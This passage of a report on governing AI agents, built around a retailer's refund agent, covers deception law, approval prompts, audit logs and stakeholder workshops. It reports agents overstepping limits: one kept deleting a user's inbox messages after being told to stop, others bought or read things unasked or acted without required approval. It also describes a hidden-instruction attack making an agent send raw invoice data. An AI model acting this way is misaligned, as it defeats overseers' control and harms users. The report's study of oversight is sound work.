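| "It asks you before every purchase" | Look in the logs for purchases without an approval |
| "An outside firm tested it against prompt injection" | Ask for the firm's report, its date and the version tested |
| "We take safety seriously" | Hardly at all |
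| Nothing | Only by showing that the silence makes other claims misleading |

The last two rows show a weakness in relying on deception law. A company takes more risk by publishing specific test results, which regulators can check, than by publishing vague principles or nothing. Most of the empty fields in the index would not be deceptive in themselves. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. The FTC is unlikely to impose them. Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims but should not become an overarching regulator of the technology (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

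In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson also opposed an FTC order against the developer Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because other people would be using it to deceive. The agency later cancelled the order under his leadership. It would still be risky for developers to assume that only deployers need to worry. On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent safety and security incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* (2026). The subpoenas do not mean that either company broke the law.

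Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to hold leading AI developers to the safety commitments they made at the White House around the end of September. Based on Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story", he also predicts that companies will need tamper-proof logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced. He calls this a de facto federal standard, although the FTC has not made it a rule. Even without a rule, a company accused of a false claim would be better off with such logs.

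Criminal law may be harder to apply to agents. Zweifel-Keegan cites Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who argued that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, which is hard to show when an agent broke in without being told to.

Buyers can easily prepare for a dispute over a developer's claims. Staufer and colleagues archived every web page they cited because companies edit their sites. A retailer choosing a platform should do the same with the product page, system card and security documents, and keep the dated copies with the contract. The retailer could then prove, for example, that the product page promised approval before every payment when the contract was signed, even if the developer has since rewritten the page.

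## How agents warn users while they work

An agent's software can warn users just before an action takes effect and record their answer. These warnings communicate risk less well than the records suggest, because people approve most of what agents ask for and often misunderstand what they are approving.

### Five kinds of message

| Feature | When it appears | What it tells the user | Record it can leave |
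|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Before a single action | What the agent wants to do, sometimes with the reason it is risky | The request, the answer and the time |
| Plan preview | Before the work starts | The steps the agent intends to take | The plan and any changes the user asked for |
| Live view, or "watch" mode | During the work | What the agent is doing now | Interruptions, but not whether anyone was watching |
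| Action history | During and after the work | Past steps, often with screenshots | The steps, and possibly who opened them |
| Stop and undo controls | During and after the work | That the user can halt or reverse something | What the user halted or reversed, and when |

Approval prompts differ widely in how much they explain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Its analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt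 was uninformative.

A live view requires more attention from the user. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first observed eight people using existing agents. Six said they could take over the agent's screen but were still unsure when to check it, so they had to keep watching or risk missing an error. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched a recording of an agent using websites with manipulative designs. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, so a participant who looked away would have approved everything.

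Stop controls need to work even when the agent ignores its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Permissions can also be hard to withdraw. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke its access to a folder in an existing session. New sessions started without that access, but reopening the old one restored it.

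### How people use Claude Code's prompts

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change and shell command (an instruction that runs directly on the user's computer). Anthropic has published two sets of figures on how users responded.

| Measure | Result | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions | Interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025; published February 2026 |
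| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% at around 10 sessions; about 9% for experienced users | Interactive use; published February 2026 |
| Permission prompts approved | 97% | Claude Code users; published August 2026 |
| Plans rejected | 39% | Claude Code users; published August 2026 |
| Users who had written a rule letting some shell commands run unasked | 49.5% | Active users of the command-line version, June 2026 |
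| Sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% | Interactive sessions; published August 2026 |

A turn is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the first two rows as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence about risk. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

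Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats the 97% approval rate for commands as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because most of the commands were probably safe. The lower approval rate for plans is better evidence, although it reflects users' taste as well as their caution. A user can reject a plan because it is dull or too complicated, while a request to list the files in a folder gives them nothing to object to.

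Anthropic therefore paid for a direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

| | Dangerous commands stopped (of 1,053) |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automatic check | 937 (89%) |
| Stopped by the check but approved by the tester | 800 |
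| Stopped by the tester but allowed by the check | 6 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. A developer whose live database was at stake might read more carefully, though probably not carefully enough to eliminate a difference this large.

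The same figures show that a second review by these testers would have stopped only six commands that the check missed, bringing the total stopped to 943. Another 110 would have got past both.

### Whether better wording helps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

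Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
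| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It left the user to decide whether that broke the original instruction.

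Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the same facts differently reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. The study is reasonable evidence for showing people what led up to a request, but only weak evidence about which layout is best.

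People who saw the short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with about 86% among Anthropic's testers. Both the commands and the conditions differed. The volunteers knew that their only task was to review requests, and they should have refused half of them. The testers were busy with other work and saw one bad request among many good ones, which is closer to how people use agents. Even the best prompt in the volunteer study would therefore probably be less effective in the workplace.

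For the refund agent, a short prompt might read, "Refund £140 on order 5521?" A fuller one could read, "Refund £140 on order 5521 to a card added today. The agent already refunded part of this order on Monday. You may not be able to recover the money." If the fuller prompt took 17 seconds longer, as the last version in the study did, the retailer would spend about an extra half hour a week on 100 large claims. A developer who answers hundreds of prompts in one session could not spare an extra 17 seconds for each.

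The third sentence of that prompt matters as well. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts state whether an action can be reversed. They also want users to be able to reject one action without ruling out the whole approach, or to rule out the approach without rejecting the action itself. An employee who refuses the £140 refund may want the agent to check the card and ask again, or to leave that customer's claims alone.

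### When to interrupt

Zhou and colleagues tested when agents should ask for confirmation. In their study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant tried a version in which the agent asked for confirmation only at the end and one in which it also paused at points chosen using a formula that compared the time a check takes with the time needed to redo bad work. Tasks with pauses took 229 seconds on average instead of 265, or 13.54% less time, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the version with pauses.

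Pauses cut the total time by about 29% when the agent made an error early, made almost no difference when the error came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. The time saved was rework, so these results support plan previews and early check-ins for long tasks. They don't show that people would catch a harmful action, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error and the formula assumed the agent could fix any error by redoing the work. For the refund agent, the most important pause comes just before the payment, even if it saves no time.

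A warning's effect may also wear off quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect in two. The instructions had explained that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants missed the defect in 43 of the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results.

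When a hidden defect came right after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When they had completed one correct task in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The second group included only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But the result is consistent with the failure of the general warning at the start of the session. It suggests that a retailer should put the warning about hidden instructions beside the suspicious email instead of relying on last month's training.

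Knowing about the risks may not be enough to make users read prompts either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September 2026. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, the sample does not represent all developers, and awareness is unlikely to cause carelessness. Still, the survey provides no evidence that telling staff about incidents will make them read prompts.

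### Whether fewer prompts preserve attention

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The argument is that each harmless prompt leads users to expect that the next will be harmless too. Some users then turn the prompts off, which also removes the warning about the rare dangerous action. A "don't ask again" button treats repeated approval as a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues say software should not do this, since repeated approval may only show that the user was tired.

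The usual solution is to ask users less often, and only about risky actions, so that they take each prompt seriously. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a preview in March 2026, works roughly this way. An AI model that classifies actions as safe or risky lets most proceed and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

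Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more code submissions.

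None of this shows that people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Auto mode stopped more dangerous commands in the tester study because the classifier made the decision, and Anthropic did not measure how attentive users were afterwards. When Claude Code returns to manual approval after a run of blocks, the decision falls to reviewers like those who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. That prompt should at least show what the classifier blocked and why.

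Yan tested the reply more directly, with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How the assistant got permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
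|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user set a rule for each of four categories: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Removing eight of the 18 prompts did not make people refuse more of the unrequested actions. Those who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved the actions when asked. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, though that can't be confirmed from the study. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

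Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not refute the case for prompting people less often during a long working day. Frequent prompts do seem to dull attention, but nobody has shown that less frequent ones restore it. The safer reason to remove a prompt is that something more reliable can make the decision. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

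Anthropic also argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The tester study supports the first point. The ability to monitor and intervene is a demanding standard, and it matters for any law that requires human oversight, because a company would need evidence that its staff can intervene in time.

### What a logged approval proves

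A reliable log entry proves which account someone used to click "approve" on a request, and when, but even that depends on how the developer built the log. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that the chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking. A technical record in the browser marked the action as not requiring approval. An entry that reads only "approved" could therefore record approval by a person, a standing rule or a model, and an investigator would need to know which.

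The entry should also identify exactly what the person approved. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the specific tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes before the action runs. Without this, an employee's approval of a £140 refund to one card could appear to authorise a payment to another.

An approval click does not show that the person understood the risk. In the volunteer study, people who saw the short prompt answered only 57.1% of the comprehension questions correctly, and a log would not distinguish their informed approvals from their uninformed ones. Asking people how confident they were would not reliably reveal the difference either. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the hidden defect.

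Activity is also a poor measure of how carefully someone reviews. Participants who caught the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, but they spent a larger share of that time not typing. Counting keystrokes could therefore rank a careful reader below a careless one. Very short response times can indicate rubber-stamping, but a long response time may only mean that the employee took a break.

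Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing what their agents did. For each approval, the retailer should save the full text of the prompt, the earlier steps it displayed, the exact payment, the time taken and whether a person or a rule approved it. An investigator could then establish what the employee could have known.

Testing employees on past claims with known errors would help show whether they use that chance. Anthropic's tester study suggests a more realistic test. The retailer would occasionally mix a false claim in with the real ones, block its payment whatever the employee decided, and record who refused it. The retailer should tell employees that it runs these tests and show them their results. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results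 of their earlier work. Practice may explain some of that improvement.

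## Workshops and interactive tools for finding and discussing risks

Workshops and interactive tools can involve people while they can still question the risk assessment, test it and add to it, whereas warnings inside a product reach them only after someone has decided what the agent may do. In several studies, such methods helped groups produce longer lists of risks, but most of these studies concern chatbots and other AI systems that are not agents. There is little public evidence that anyone has changed an agent because the people affected asked for it.

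### What people can add to a document

A risk register contains only what its writers thought of. Suppose the retailer invites two support employees, a warehouse manager and three customers to discuss the register for its refund agent. The register assumes that customers will complain if the agent wrongly refuses them, but one customer says she would give up on a £15 refund rather than complain. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of wrongful refusals. The warehouse manager points out that returned parcels can wait four days for a scan after a bank holiday, and the agent will treat those parcels as missing. The risk team ranked mistaken payments first, but the support employees would rank wrongful refusals first because they take the angry calls.

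These people can improve the assessment without understanding AI, but they need a chance to speak before launch, and someone with the authority to act on what they say.

Interactive model cards were an earlier attempt to involve readers more actively. A model card describes an AI model's intended uses and test results, and an interactive one also lets readers try the model on their own examples. This helps them question a developer's claims, but the problems they find can't lead to changes unless someone collects them.

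### Brainstorming with an AI assistant

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied when AI should help a team list a system's possible effects. They ran 15 workshops of an hour and 45 minutes each in Cambridge, Oxford and London in June and July 2025. Five workshops with 28 people helped design an AI assistant, and ten more with 54 people tested it. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and most were researchers or worked in the private sector.

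The teams played the developers of a chatbot companion for emotional support or, in four of the test workshops, a medical system for allocating donated kidneys. Neither system was an agent. Each team listed benefits and risks, grouped them and proposed safeguards, using one of three methods:

- **Futures Wheel:** The team writes a development in the middle of a page and keeps asking what would happen next, adding the answers in three rings. If the refund agent pays claims under £100 automatically, customers may learn the limit, and some may then split a large claim into smaller ones.
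- **Empathy mapping:** The team picks a stakeholder and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels.
- **Free-form brainstorming:** The team starts with a blank page. The researchers used this method for comparison, and only with the chatbot.

The first version of the assistant posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes. Participants found it intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only on request. It gave hints, grouped the team's notes and looked up real incidents.

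| Ideas produced | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Safeguards | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot and 41% more about the kidney system. (The paper's text gives 22% for the kidney system, which does not match its table.) The number of risks rose much less, by 20% and 10% respectively. A company that mainly wants to discover unknown risks would therefore see a smaller gain than the increase in total ideas.

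Five paid raters with experience in law or AI engineering scored each idea. For the chatbot, they rated the ideas from AI-assisted teams as more plausible and easier to apply, but hardly more original. For the kidney system, most scores were about the same with and without AI, although the raters judged the assisted teams' safeguards slightly more effective. Neither the teams nor the raters had to know anything about transplants. The assistant also used GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed, so its weak results on a specialised subject may no longer hold.

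After discussing the chatbot, participants who had used the AI assistant were also more confident about assessing risks than those who had not (3.80 out of 5, against 3.03) and less anxious (1.77 against 2.47). They were more willing to use the chatbot or recommend it to a friend. These results are surprising, since the exercise was meant to find dangers. The participants may have felt reassured by the safeguards they had proposed, but nobody tested whether their confidence was justified.

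Teams mostly turned to the assistant when they ran out of ideas or time. One participant said the team then became "less critical of what the tool said". Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. People more often raised societal and long-term risks, while the AI mostly suggested risks related to what the model could or couldn't do. Govers and colleagues therefore recommend that people begin on their own and use AI later to group ideas and look for gaps.

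Each combination of system, method and AI assistance had only one test workshop, so one talkative participant could have shifted a result. The researchers also recruited individuals instead of existing teams, where a support employee may be less frank about an agent that her own manager has just bought.

### Learning from other companies' failures

A team that has never seen an AI system fail can study failures elsewhere, if it can find relevant ones. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that searches 2,034 reported AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product. For each incident, the tool shows what happened, what the product and the incident have in common, and how a similar failure might occur in the product. It also suggests safeguards and rates the risk for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. Users can change the ratings.

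The original version compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology and the industry. It calculated relevance as follows:

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 otherwise. The term s is the similarity of their descriptions, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weights β come from training. A shared type of technology has a weight of 1.18, compared with 0.49 for a shared way of interacting with users.

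The comparison can find useful cases in other industries. For a digital wallet called Fryda, RiskLens suggested an incident in which users of Character AI, a chatbot service, could see other people's private conversations. Both products hold customer information that other customers must not see.

Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens's ranking with a simpler search based only on text similarity. GPT-4o preferred the RiskLens result in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). However, GPT-4o had also labelled the training data, so the test partly measured how well RiskLens had learned GPT-4o's preferences. The researchers checked 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

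They then asked 21 people to use the tool, including graduate students and researchers, all with recent experience of AI. Each participant chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, and rated this plan. They then explored the incidents the tool suggested, revised their diagrams if they wanted to, and rated their plans again. The revised plans scored higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, clarity and confidence. Participants agreed fairly strongly that they had considered a broader range of risks and relied more on evidence (both 4.24 out of 5), but less strongly that they had become better at setting priorities (3.52). One described their first ratings as "just like a gut feeling" and said the incident reports let them justify those ratings.

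There was no control group, and no independent evaluator judged the plans. Participants might have improved their plans just as much by thinking about them for another hour. They may also have rated the revised plans higher because they expected them to be better.

The study provides better evidence of what a tool's designers can learn from users. Participants said the comparison ignored local law, vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. One said that an incident about missing consent might not apply to a company that had already obtained it. In response, the researchers added 13 features and retrained the system. GPT-4o then preferred the RiskLens result in 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%), but its judging criteria now came from the same feedback, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

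The user study did not focus on agents, although they made up 18% of the products added to the database later, compared with 1% of the original collection. The retailer could use RiskLens to look for publicised failures of similar products, but it would probably find few cases of an agent quietly refusing valid refunds, because such mistakes rarely make the news.

### Simulated stakeholders

Recruiting real people takes time, and a company may not know whom to invite. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) uses language models to play the stakeholders. AI agents do the brainstorming, but the system they assessed was again a chatbot companion.

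The method begins with roles such as developer, user and regulator. The model playing each role names other roles that affect the system or are affected by it, and this process stops when no new roles appear or after a set number of rounds. The software then links the roles into a network and passes suggested risks along the links, so that the model playing each role can build on earlier suggestions from the others. In the version that worked best, closely related roles form clusters, with a few links between clusters.

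Finally, the software ranks the risks by who raised them. One ranking uses betweenness centrality, which measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. A risk's score is the sum of this measure for every role that raised it, which favours risks raised by people who connect otherwise separate groups. For instance, a simulated parent raised the danger that a child would rely on the chatbot and fail to develop real friendships, and a simulated IT manager raised the more familiar problem of crashes under heavy demand.

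Zhou and colleagues compared the results with 244 risks that 45 people had identified in workshops for a study by Govers and colleagues. On a five-point scale, the network's risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those of a single model. But only risks that matched one of the 244 received a score, so any risk that no workshop participant had thought of was excluded. None of the tested systems produced a match for 136 of the 244 workshop risks.

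A second test used the simulated risks as a starting point for real people. Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, formed 11 teams and worked through a Futures Wheel. Five teams first read a list of risks from the earlier workshops, while the other six first read an equally long list from the simulated network.

| Average risks per team | After reading the workshop list | After reading the simulated list |
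|---|---|---|
| First ring (immediate consequences) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the simulated list raised more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4), but slightly fewer about privacy and security (1.0 against 1.5). The researchers counted and classified the risks but didn't measure their quality, so a consequence three steps away counts the same whether it is an important discovery or far-fetched. The sample was also small, with only eleven teams. The study doesn't independently confirm the findings of Govers and colleagues, since the two studies share workshop data and an author.

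### Can simulated people replace real ones?

The main argument for replacement is that a company can consult dozens of simulated roles without arranging a meeting. These can include people it would never have thought to invite. Simulation can also reveal disagreement that a single risk score might hide. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had a language model assess three imagined systems from different stakeholders' viewpoints. They counted a conflict whenever at least two roles disagreed about whether something was a risk.

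| System | Roles | Possible risks | Risks with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection that blocks customers' transactions | 8 | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Self-driving vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Medical assistant that decides who needs surgery | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |

Fraud analysts, patients and their families, and transport regulators were among the roles that flagged a relatively large share of the risks. The percentages overstate how divided the roles were, because even one dissenter among nine counted as a conflict. The roles' reasons are more useful than the totals. One role might accept a risk because a person reviews every decision, while another might object despite that review. The retailer could likewise ask its customers whether an employee's review would make them accept a refusal.

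But no real patient or fraud analyst took part. The percentages show how a model's answers change with the role it plays, and real patients might agree more or less, or worry about something else. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that invented stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations.

Zhou and colleagues warn more emphatically that simulated people may be "algorithmic caricatures" of marginalised communities, and that organisations must not give the results to auditors or regulators as a substitute for evidence from real stakeholders. They recommend using simulation to prepare for a workshop. For example, if a simulated mental health advocate raises a serious risk, the organisers have a reason to recruit a real one.

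The refund agent shows why this limit is necessary. A simulated warehouse manager would not know about the four-day delay unless someone had told the model. A simulated customer also has no money at stake, can't switch to another retailer and can't consent on behalf of real customers. The retailer can use the simulated customer's suggestions to plan its questions, but should not count the simulation as a participant.

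### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, a small group talks through an invented incident while a facilitator gradually reveals new information. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide, sets out a one-hour session for three to five staff, executives or board members. Participants first see the scenario on the day. The facilitator explains that the aim is to find gaps in the organisation's systems without blaming anyone.

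Much of the value comes from asking for specifics. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where the organisation keeps it. The session ends with up to three priority issues and one to three actions the organisation could take within a few months. Each action needs an owner, and the facilitator circulates a summary afterwards.

The guide's three scenarios involve a customer chatbot, a recruitment screening tool and a grant application written with AI. None involves an agent, but the format is easy to adapt. The retailer could use this invented scenario:

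| Minutes | What the facilitator reveals | What the group has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Overnight, the agent paid 140 refunds to cards added that day. It is still running. | Who can stop it, and how? |
| 20–30 | The employee who knows the stop control is on leave. | Who is the deputy, and has that person ever used the control? |
| 30–40 | The developer says the model provider replaced the model last week. | Who should have told the retailer, and who should have repeated the tests? |
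| 40–50 | Customers ask whether someone has stolen their card details. | Who replies, and what can the retailer truthfully say? |
| 50–60 | Nothing new. | Which gaps matter most, and who will fix each one? |

Agents may keep acting while people discuss the problem, which adds a time pressure that many other scenarios lack. The facilitator could announce another £300 of refunds every five minutes until somebody explains how to stop the refunds.

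Governments have run larger exercises on AI incidents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as Cabinet members. In *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA describes two exercises it held with companies and government partners. Lessons from these exercises feed into a guide to working together on AI security incidents.

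Both programmes concern cooperation during a crisis, and neither describes a consultation with people affected by a particular agent. The Australian guide doesn't list customers among its possible participants. A staff exercise can reveal that nobody knows where the stop control is, but the retailer has to show its message about the incident to some customers to find out whether customers would understand it.

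### Looking for a consultation that changed an agent

A brief search found no public account of a consultation in which affected people were invited to take part and their input changed a decision about a specific agent in real use. Companies may hold such consultations privately. The closest published cases each lack at least one of these elements.

The largest forum concerned agents in general. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part in November 2025. They questioned experts and talked in small groups. In the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the organisers explain that participants learn about the options and their trade-offs before giving an opinion. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on the forum.

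Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks. They were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of assuming them. Cohere's chief AI officer responded that the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. The account includes no example of a company changing a product decision as a result.

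People often approve harmful actions without noticing, so a company could reasonably choose a spending limit or an automatic check instead of another approval prompt. It should then explain that choice to the participants, who asked for control and may not see a hidden check as a replacement.

*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) draws on three workshops about designing agents, with 8, 6 and 43 participants. The first two included priests, journalists and retirees, who completed a story about waking up to find that something extraordinary or awful had happened with an AI agent. The workshops explored future designs rather than deciding what to do with an agent already in service.

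*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing how a concern leads to a change, although it studied a treatment-planning tool and not an agent. It followed the tool's use in cancer care for a year through interviews, workshops and observed tasks with 42 hospital staff. Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months staff began to worry about their skills. One specialist said "My intuition is rusting", and another participant accepted the tool's suggestions without knowing the reasons for them.

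When staff asked for a way to understand and question the tool's suggestions, the researchers added a display of who had decided what, when and why. Clinicians could see these records but management could not, and the hospital kept them separate from performance data. The study documents both the complaint and the response, but patients did not take part and the researchers made the change themselves.

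*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) lets members of an online community propose a new behaviour for a shared bot, test it and vote on it. A proposal needs three votes by default before anyone can deploy it. Members must judge at least one example of the bot's behaviour before they vote.

The software generates examples likely to cause disagreement. For instance, if a proposal tells the bot to react to "inappropriate language", the examples might show that members interpret the phrase differently. In a separate test with 90 people, these examples scored 4.1 out of 5 for revealing ways to improve a bot's instructions, compared with 3.5 for ordinary test cases.

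In a five-day trial, 31 people from six communities on the chat platform Discord made 137 proposals and deployed 69 tasks. One group created a welcome for fans of its country band, and another had the bot calm angry members in a cowboy's voice. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, so the trial doesn't show how many people would contribute unprompted.

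Kuo and colleagues call these bots AI agents, but each one only answers single messages, so a bad decision does little harm. Participation was also uneven. The six communities had 594 members in total, and in the largest, six participants designed a bot for 429 people. Similarly, a retailer that consults six customers can learn about new risks, but it can't claim that its customers as a whole have agreed to the agent.

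Workers may be easier to reach than customers but still have little influence. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) warns that they can become responsible for explaining or carrying out an AI system's decisions without the authority to do so properly. It recommends asking before deployment where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output and what workers will therefore need. For the refund inbox, an employee who has to defend the agent's refusals should be able to overturn them. A company can also test its agent through a regulator's programme, but that does not replace asking the people who will work with it.

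### Records that separate engagement from display

The retailer needs records of the whole exchange to show that workshop participants had a chance to influence the agent, because a photograph proves only that they attended.

| Record | What the refund agent's file should contain | What would suggest a display |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Whom the retailer invited, how it chose them, who declined and what information they received | A headcount |
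| Contributions | Each person's concern in their own words, including objections | "Participants were positive about the agent" |
| Changes | The old and new versions of the rule or setting, the date and the person responsible | "We will take the feedback into account" |
| Refused advice | The suggestion, the reason for refusing it, who decided and the reply to the participant | No mention of it |

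The invitation list can show bias in how the retailer chose participants. If the retailer invites only customers who received their refunds, it will hear little about wrongful refusals. If it holds the workshop after signing the contract and announcing the launch, participants can still help improve the settings, but they can no longer influence whether the retailer uses an agent at all.

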